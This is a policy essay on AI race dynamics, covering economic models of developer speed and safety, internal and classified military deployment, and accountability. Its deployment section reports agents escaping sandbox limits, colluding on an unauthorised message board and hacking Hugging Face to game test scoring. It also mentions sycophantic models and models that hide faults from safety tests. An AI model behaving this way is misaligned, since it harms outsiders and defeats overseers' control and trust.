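Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity between states has two sources. One is existing hostility. The United States ignored some warnings about the atomic bomb because it feared a German one, and it presumably would have taken fewer risks if Britain had been the only other country building one. The other is the amount of power at stake. Even bitter enemies take few safety risks to get a slightly better tank, because it would add little to their power.

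Peace would reduce the hostility, but superintelligence would offer as much power as before. A government might be alarmed if any foreign country, even a friendly one, controlled such a system. In the example of six developers, I assumed that peace would lower foreign enmity from 0.9 to 0.4. If it fell only to 0.6, the chance of disaster would be 68% instead of 58%, and peace would remove less than half as much of the risk.

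### An experiment with people

All these models assume that developers calculate their responses to rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how real people played a similar game. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, of whom 44% were from South Africa and 11% from Poland.

Each participant ran an imaginary company that raced against one other participant's. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development might lose everything. This risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum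 of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The groups facing maximum risks of 60% and 90% behaved almost identically, and people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict what they did in the race. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90%, and that people who liked risk would make more unsafe choices.

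The researchers added the 10% group later, and it behaved differently from the others. Most of their analysis indicates that it made more unsafe choices, as one would expect, but a caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

The findings about rivals need confirmation because they come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data. The clearest finding is that people copied their rivals, with the odds of an unsafe choice about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. In an analysis that allowed for such differences, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds by only about a third for someone who had just played safe, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

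The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

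The experiment also cannot show how much of the recklessness was due to competition, because every player had exactly one rival and unsafe development had a higher payoff in every round anyway. It did not vary the enmity between players. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game left out the hazard externality, which is the main reason to worry about races.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of rivals, but its players were AI language models. Seven models played the same game in groups of two to five. Adding players had no consistent effect, and the pattern differed between models. Some models also stated the rules correctly but failed to track who was ahead or miscalculated their potential winnings, so their choices are poor evidence of how a company or government would behave.

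## How much of a developer's speed comes from the commercial prize

A company may hurry because it wants to beat its rivals, or because it wants its money sooner and other people will bear most of the danger. The Armstrong model can't separate these motives because its teams gain nothing from speed except a better chance of winning. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, does separate them in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model has three companies in one country and no foreign rival, so all their racing is commercial and peace between states would not reduce it.

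The race covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, capability research gets 50%, safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which Gan interprets as misalignment. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies all come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which calls them tentative.

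### The value of a month

Slowing down gives safety researchers longer to learn, which makes every later stage less dangerous. But it also means more months of living with models that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month and measures it as a fall in cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly rates at which a catastrophe might occur. If the cumulative hazard is H, the chance of catastrophe is

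1 − e^(−H)

A 75% chance of catastrophe therefore corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. At full speed, the value of a month is 8.3%, so one more month lowers the hazard by 0.083. If all three companies took a month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

In Gan's main scenario, an extra month of delay becomes less valuable as companies slow down. Each company therefore slows until another month is no longer worth what it costs, a point Gan calls the company's hurdle.

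For a single company, a month's delay postpones profits, which lowers their value by 0.25% at Gan's discount rate of 3% a year. It also makes the company less likely to win the contest prize. A month's head start improves a company's odds against each rival by about 8%, so a month's delay lowers a one-in-three chance of winning to about 31.7%, a relative drop of about 5%. The prize makes up half of what a company expects to have if there is no catastrophe, so the lower chance of winning reduces that total by another 2.5%.

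The delay thus costs the company 2.75% of its expected value, but it reduces only the danger from the company's own research, which is a third of the total. A month has to be worth three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before the company will accept it. With N companies, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the surviving companies will be worth.

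| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Amount per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50% |
| Contest | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5% |
| Total for a racing company | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | about 8.3% |

A common rule delays all the companies together, so none loses ground to a rival, and it reflects all the danger. The only remaining hurdle is the 0.25% for discounting.

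### Three companies with and without a prize

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
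| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row almost stops research. AI still arrives eventually because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. After 69 months they would have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, so even a tiny share of it would be enough to develop AI. Investors seem unlikely to keep paying for this growth while research has nearly stopped. The rule with a 12-month limit is more plausible, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

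A government might want to cap both the monthly risk and the delay. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that the government can guarantee both caps only if it knows the minimum that safety researchers will learn in the time available.

Competition raises the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 6% to 75%. Removing the contest first lowers it to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each company instead first had to take account of all the danger its own research created, perhaps because of a perfect liability law, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would close the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

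The order in which the two causes are removed matters because they multiply each other. The racing hurdle equals 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%), where the 3 comes from the hazard externality and the 2.5% from the contest. Removing either cause leaves a much smaller number, so whichever is removed first can seem responsible for most of the danger. Quoting the 91% alone would therefore be misleading.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges for companies to share computing power and data, and charges them a fee for the extra risk from the faster progress that results. The fee would address only the risk added by sharing, and setting it would depend on someone being able to estimate that risk.

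### How much the results depend on the assumptions

Gan inferred the 7.5% rather than measuring it. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, calculated the value of a month at that speed, and attributed to the contest whatever discounting and the hazard externality could not explain. If real companies race partly because they underestimate the danger, or because their government wants to stay ahead of China, this method would count those motives as commercial competition too. The model also has no foreign rival, so it cannot show that foreign rivals don't matter.

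The resulting contest is not extreme, since a company that finished a year ahead of two equally matched rivals would win the prize 55% of the time. But the results are very sensitive to how much a head start matters. If it mattered half as much, the chance of catastrophe would be 49%, and if it mattered twice as much, 81%.

The discount rate of 3% a year also seems low, since most investors in technology companies want a higher return. At 20% a year, discounting and the hazard externality would account for about 4.6% of the 8.3% hurdle, leaving only 3.7% for the contest. Much of what Gan attributes to rivalry could therefore be ordinary impatience for returns, which a company with no rivals would also have.

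The 75% chance of catastrophe matters even more. Gan repeated the calculation with 25%.

| | 75% chance at full speed | 25% chance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Racing hurdle per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| How much of the gap closes if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| How much the contest closes if it goes second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

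At 25%, the hazard externality explains more of the gap than the contest does. Below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality would make companies race at least as fast as Gan assumed, even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%, as Gan notes, but those researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed race. On this model, people who consider AI less dangerous should blame the contest less for the speed of development.

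Gan also left out the money companies earn from customers during the race. When four companies race, they spend 95% of their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, leaving none for customers. A company with Anthropic's bills for computing power could not do this for long. The need for sales would therefore limit how hard companies could race, but sales could also encourage racing, since new models sell much better than old ones. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan does give customer services a value, and finishing sooner has the benefit of freeing computing power for customers. The net effect on speed is unclear.

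Some of the conclusions hold up well in Gan's own checks. When Gan changed the assumptions one at a time, removing the contest first always closed 69% to 96% of the gap, and the average over the two orders fell below half only in the 25% case. Doubling the takeoff period to 36 months made little difference. When the takeoff period was shorter than about 13 months, no contest could make companies choose exactly 50% research, but with the original contest they raced even harder, at 95%.

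The checks support the claim that companies race faster than they would jointly choose and that the contest is an important reason, but they don't support any particular percentage. All the benefits of delay depend on safety researchers using the time well. If they learned nothing, a month of delay would have negative value at every speed, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

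### More companies and better audits

Adding a company gives each of the others one more rival to beat and makes each responsible for a smaller share of the total danger. The hurdle rises from 5.0% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Gan assumes that each company has its own supply, so a new company does not take computing power from the others.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume the opposite, that companies divide a fixed pool of resources, and still find that adding companies increases speed and reduces safety. They also find that once there are enough companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects success to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took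 part, so it might as well try to win. This may be why some executives call for regulation while spending billions on the technology.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always speeds up the race. But when there are few companies, it can also make the outcome safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety. Limits on computing power could therefore make the outcome less safe in a market with two or three companies.

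Competition elsewhere in the industry can increase spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition among the businesses that build products on a model generally has this effect, because an unsafe model costs them money. But the analysis leaves out catastrophic risk, and these businesses would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe.

Safety audits help less if companies can still go as fast as they like. Suppose auditors made every company raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. In Gan's model, the companies would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same amount of safety research, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, companies would still race faster,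 which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord of September 2026, which calls for audits but does not limit speed. A fall from 75% to 54% would still be a large improvement. The result also does not account for the most direct way an audit could slow a company down, by finding a fault that stops a launch. OpenAI's internal tests found such a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. An outside auditor with the power to block a model would in effect limit speed, at least for companies whose models failed.

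Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability research immediately. No company could get ahead, and each one's discoveries would speed up all the others, so each would have to consider all the danger its research added. In practice, companies would publish late or keep their best ideas secret, and foreign developers could read whatever they published.

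### When one company slows down

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Gan's numbers are a little more encouraging. If one of the three companies cut its capability research to 0.06%, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve.

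Most of this improvement comes from the change in the company's own research, which had been causing a third of the danger. If its rivals had not reacted, the chance would still have fallen to about 61%. The rivals slow down only slightly because they are still competing with each other.

By Gan's formulas, slowing down cuts the company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 1%. The company's expected value falls by about a fifth, even allowing for the lower chance of catastrophe, while each rival's more than doubles. A promise by all three to go slowly would break down unless someone enforced it, because each could gain by speeding up again.

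Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, if one company credibly commits to going more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what every surviving company keeps, they speed up when one company slows down modestly.

An important limitation of both models is that companies choose their speed once and cannot change it in response to a rival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1, and there is danger only when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety.

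In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing strategy, the company that is behind races to catch up. This adds no danger, because the danger depends only on the leader's capability. The leader may stop and wait, and once the companies are level, they advance together no faster than safety allows. The leader gives up its lead because it expects its rival to be careful too after catching up. But if safety is too far behind, waiting takes too long and the leader keeps racing.

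Whether this works depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which that profit falls as its rival's capability grows. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as a single "effective hazard" and find three cases.

| Effective hazard | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Companies that start level with safety cannot keep pacing |
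| Between the two limits | Either pacing or racing can last |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing can last, but constant racing cannot |

In the middle case, both companies would generally be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down itself. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too. The outcome therefore depends on what each company expects the other to do. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was too short to test this, because its rivals had little time to respond.

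Secrecy makes pacing harder, since companies use their newest models internally before anyone else sees them. If safety improves at half the companies' top speed, a company that races secretly for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In the middle case, pacing can therefore last only if companies reveal their models soon enough after building them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay between building and revealing a model by working inside the companies.

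But better monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, a company that stops can never start again. If companies have little trust that their rivals will ever stop, they race until a disaster happens. With moderate trust, somewhat faster monitoring can make matters worse, because each company would rather wait to see its rival stop first. To help, monitoring has to be so fast that a company that stops can expect its rival to follow almost at once.

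## Public product launches and classified or internal use

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a company can build an AI system in secret, but the system poses no danger until the company deploys it. This simplifies the mathematics, but it is hard to reconcile with the break-ins of 2026, when no customer was using the models involved.

| What happened | When | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July |
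| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during hacking tests that had the wrong settings | From April | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent in training evaded the limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. In an investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic's earliest case did not become public for at least three months, though the company may not have known about it for most of that time.

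OpenAI and Anthropic had told these agents to hack something, so the agents exceeded an assignment rather than inventing one. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The attack is still a clear case of a system pursuing a good score in a way its developer did not intend, and it harmed outsiders without a public launch. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures, also in secret.

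### Three forms of deployment

| | Public launch | Internal deployment | Classified use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test the model first | The developer, hired testers and sometimes government institutes | The developer, and any outsiders it invites | The developer, the agency and cleared contractors, as well as the public if the model is already on sale |
| Who meets its failures | Up to hundreds of millions of users | Employees, and outsiders if the model gets online | Officials and soldiers, and the people their decisions affect |
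| Authority and tools | Whatever customers give it, usually with full safeguards | The developer's own code, training data and tests, often with weaker safeguards | Secret data, military planning and hacking, with safeguards that the two sides negotiate |
| How quickly faults come to light | Often within days | Days to months | Possibly never in public |
| Whether anyone can withdraw it | The developer can, unless it has published the weights | The developer can, at once | Mainly the government, and replacing a model may take months |

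A public launch reveals faults quickly because rare faults take many attempts to find. If a model does something dangerous with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance of seeing this at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model has a fault that appears once in a million uses. A tester who runs 10,000 trials has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A public service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce it about 100 times a day, and some of the users who saw it would post the result online. A secret project with 20,000 requests a day would produce it about once every 50 days, and whoever saw it might take it for a glitch.

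On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. If a model on a classified network flattered a general in the same way, he might not complain.

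When public use reveals a fault, the failure has already affected someone. Public use also reveals only the faults it can trigger. A model might behave well for millions of customers but badly once it has access to a military network or to the code that trains its successor. Bengio and colleagues describe models that can tell a test from real use, and such models can presumably also tell office work from military operations.

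### Inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer, found almost no governance of companies' use of their own most advanced systems. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), this use lasts for weeks or months before a possible public release. Companies spend part of that time on safety testing, so a long period of internal use may be a sign of caution.

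*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists three ways internal use differs from public use: the model may have different settings, different people can access it, and they use it for different work. For example, companies often give their researchers a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. This helps with research because researchers can't measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to discuss hacking. But it also means that a company's most capable model may have the fewest safeguards.

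The work that models do inside a developer may be more worrying. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses the term "privileged tasks" for work that shapes the developer's own research and infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating models and doing safety research. A faulty model used by a customer might ruin a spreadsheet, but one that writes training data could pass the fault on to its successor, and one that helps run safety tests could hide the fault from the people looking for it.

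Employees have advantages over the public as testers. Many are experts, and the company can record everything the model does and switch it off without consulting anyone. But OpenAI had these advantages in July and still took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to trace it to its own agents.

### How frontier models reached secret networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of documents about the contracts through a lawsuit (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and these prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks.

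Anthropic's Claude entered classified use early, largely through Maven, a military data platform run by Palantir. Anthropic has said that national security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other work. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the military also used Anthropic's models during the Iran conflict and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

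Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes", and on 3 March 2026 it formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded the company from Pentagon contracts. By then, xAI and OpenAI had reached agreements for classified work. Google followed in April with a deal that reportedly covers "any lawful government purpose", according to Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*.

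On 1 May the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight suppliers: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The deals cover networks at Impact Level 6, which is for information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026), and Impact Level 7, which is for more sensitive material.

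The announcement does not mention safety testing. It cites as evidence of success the number of people using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, and the number of prompts they had typed. In a letter of 6 July to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of its testing or safeguards. She asked how the department checks AI-generated targeting information and why it had chosen Reflection, which had never released a model to the public.

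Reflection is an extreme case, because soldiers could be among the first people outside the company to use its models. The other suppliers with models of their own had already released some to the public. The Pentagon's 30-day target also runs from a model's public release, so customers would normally have a few weeks to discover its faults before the military used it. That is an advantage over a system a government builds entirely in secret, as long as the military version is the same as the public one.

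### Models that seldom refuse

The model a government customer receives may not be the same as the public one. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in one of the released contract documents calling for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed to Biddle that the document was the signed version, but a few hours later said to disregard the confirmation. The document is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but not that OpenAI supplied one.

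Outsiders cannot verify most of the safeguards OpenAI describes for military use of its models. *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own safety systems, and that OpenAI employees with security clearances stay involved. The company also says it does not provide models with the "guardrails off". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI published principles in July that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions".

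The armed forces have an understandable reason to dislike refusals. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the judges found this concern reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

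Training a model to refuse less would not make it better aligned. A refusal is visible, and the officer who receives one can complain or use another model. A model with its own goals might obey every order until disobeying served those goals. Fewer refusals would also make it easier for careless or malicious users to do harm.

The dispute may discourage other companies from setting limits. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials argued that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to exclusion. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

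### Withdrawing a secret model

Anthropic told the appeals court that it could not see what Claude was doing on classified systems and had no "kill switch", Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. This lack of access helped Anthropic answer the charge that it might interfere with military operations, but it also reduces safety, because a developer that discovers a dangerous fault can only warn the government and offer a new version. OpenAI may have more control, since it runs its own safety systems in the cloud.

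The government can itself withdraw a model, but this may take a long time. Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, as saying on 10 September that about 90% of this work had moved to other suppliers. He expected to finish by the end of the month, nearly seven months after the formal decision. In an emergency the Pentagon could presumably have switched Claude off sooner and done without it for a while, but that would be hardest during a war, when officers would be relying on it most. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and having several suppliers should make it easier to drop one.

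### The Chinese armed forces

China's armed forces can get a frontier model more easily, because several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. An army can copy an open-weight model onto its own network without signing a contract or telling the developer. Reuters reported in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) that a dozen Chinese military procurement notices that year had mentioned DeepSeek, while only one had mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also reported that the state-owned arms company Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Procurement notices show what an army wants to buy, but not what it has tested or put into service.

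The public can test an open-weight model thoroughly before or after an army adopts it, but the army can then retrain its copy in secret, and the developer will not see the faults that appear. The same is true of American open-weight models, including Nvidia's, which are part of the Pentagon's agreements. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, argues that openness improves safety, and it does let the Pentagon's engineers examine a model themselves.

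### The case for closed networks

A model that may be unsafe is in some ways less dangerous on a classified network than on the internet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed a network connection to reach it. A model on a network with no outside connection can't break into a company's servers, copy itself to a rented computer or persuade strangers to help it. The users have security clearances, and the agency can record what they and the model do.

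Agencies can also insist on their own tests. OpenAI's ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work, only after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Officials had said in December 2025 that it would arrive soon, but it did not arrive until 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). This was much slower than the 30-day target, although one official still described the department as "moving at wartime speed". Before the target existed, Microsoft took 18 months to put GPT-4 on its top-secret cloud (Forecast International, 2026, *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy*).

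Government versions may also be able to do less. One official told Vincent that work which took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude, because GenAI.mil could not read the official's email or build agents. Without access to email, a model also cannot do much harm through it. The official's experience may not be typical, since the Pentagon says its staff deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform in five months.

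These protections have limits. Security testing mainly looks for leaks and ways for enemies to get in, and a model can pass it while pursuing the wrong goals. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI call for real-time monitoring, but the official who led the government audit of AI projects told KJZZ that they are a memo, not a binding instruction. A closed network also protects outsiders from a model better than it protects the people inside, and if they use the model to choose targets, a wrong choice does as much damage as it would online.

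The Department of War is also making more of its data available to AI. In its January 2026 strategy, it ordered the armed forces to catalogue their data at every level of classification. An office that refuses to share data must justify the refusal within seven days, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Analysts need the data, but the change also gives a faulty model access to more of it.

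### Which laws reach internal and classified use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal deployment. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will evade its developer's oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months, and the state can keep these summaries confidential.

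SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-ins of 2026, so SB 53 might have required a report only under the deception provision, and that provision may not have applied either.

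The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* suggests that the AI Act covers systems that companies put into service for their own use, except those they develop and use only for scientific research. Much of a frontier developer's internal use is research, so companies and regulators could easily disagree about where the exception ends.

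New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single report on internal use that would satisfy all three sets of rules. In it, a developer would argue that each substantially more capable or riskier model was safe to use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* criticizes existing rules for not specifying what developers must reveal. It recommends short public summaries, with the sensitive details going to regulators and trusted auditors.

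These laws do little to regulate classified use. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. In the US, a June 2026 executive order set up voluntary tests run by the National Security Agency. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public, so they don't cover internal or military use.

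### What each race encourages

Commercial racing encourages public launches, because new models bring in most of the revenue. It also encourages internal deployment, since a company that uses its best model for research may build the next one sooner. As models get better at research, a company might eventually gain more by keeping its best model to itself, because every launch lets rivals study the model and train their own on its output. This would expose the public to fewer faulty models but leave outsiders less able to find faults.

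Interstate rivalry encourages classified use and the removal of safeguards that might obstruct an officer's work. It also gives governments a reason to keep test results secret, because an enemy could use a list of a model's faults. Peace should weaken these incentives, although armies and intelligence agencies would still want good models. It would do much less to reduce internal deployment, since companies would still have a reason to use their best models to get ahead of domestic competitors.

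## Who can hold a company or a state at war to account

Someone injured by a company's AI model can sue, and regulators, investors and customers can punish the company in other ways. People harmed when an army uses the same model in a war have few of these remedies. This is one of the main reasons to think that competition between companies is less dangerous than competition between states. The argument is fairly good for accidents of ordinary size but weaker for catastrophes.

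### What can punish a company

| Who acts | What prompts them | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|
| Injured people, through the courts | Harm that they can trace to the product | One to several years |
| Investors and securities regulators | False or misleading statements to investors | Months to years |
| Consumer regulators | Deception or unfair treatment of the public | Days for an emergency ban, years for a fine |
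| Insurers | A risk they cannot price | The next renewal, usually within a year |
| Customers | Behaviour they notice and dislike | Days |
| Staff | Conduct they consider wrong or dangerous | Days to months |
| Journalists | A leak or a visible failure | Days to months |

An injured person who sues a company can try to prove that it was careless (negligence) or that its product was defective (product liability). Product liability often requires showing that a safer design was feasible. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, including the product liability claims. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, almost two years after the boy's death. By then Character.AI had stopped children from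 having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, so a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour without a verdict.

Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors about a risk, but not for taking it. In April 2025 American authorities charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They said he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI made the app's purchases, when workers in the Philippines were making them by hand. A company that describes its dangers honestly, as Anthropic did at length in its prospectus, is much less likely to face this kind of case.

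The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection regulator, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier developers, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The FTC had not filed a lawsuit at that stage. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, which might include false claims about safety testing, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. It gets the company to sign an order and seeks fines if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an order from 2012.

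Insurers can refuse to cover a company. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from business policies. This might make some customers more cautious about using AI, but a frontier developer can operate without such insurance. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had cover of at most about $300 million for new AI risks, though one source thought the figure was much lower.

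Customers and staff can respond within days. After OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app roughly quadrupled in a day, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Within days, OpenAI amended the agreement to rule out domestic surveillance more clearly. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic four days after it sued the Pentagon, even though their employers compete with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

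Journalists depend on an organization's staff for information. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal rules at Meta that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and a senator announced an investigation the day after the story appeared.

In all these cases, people outside the company could see the harm or find evidence of it. When a misaligned model behaves well, courts and customers have nothing to act on until it starts to misbehave.

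### What protects a state

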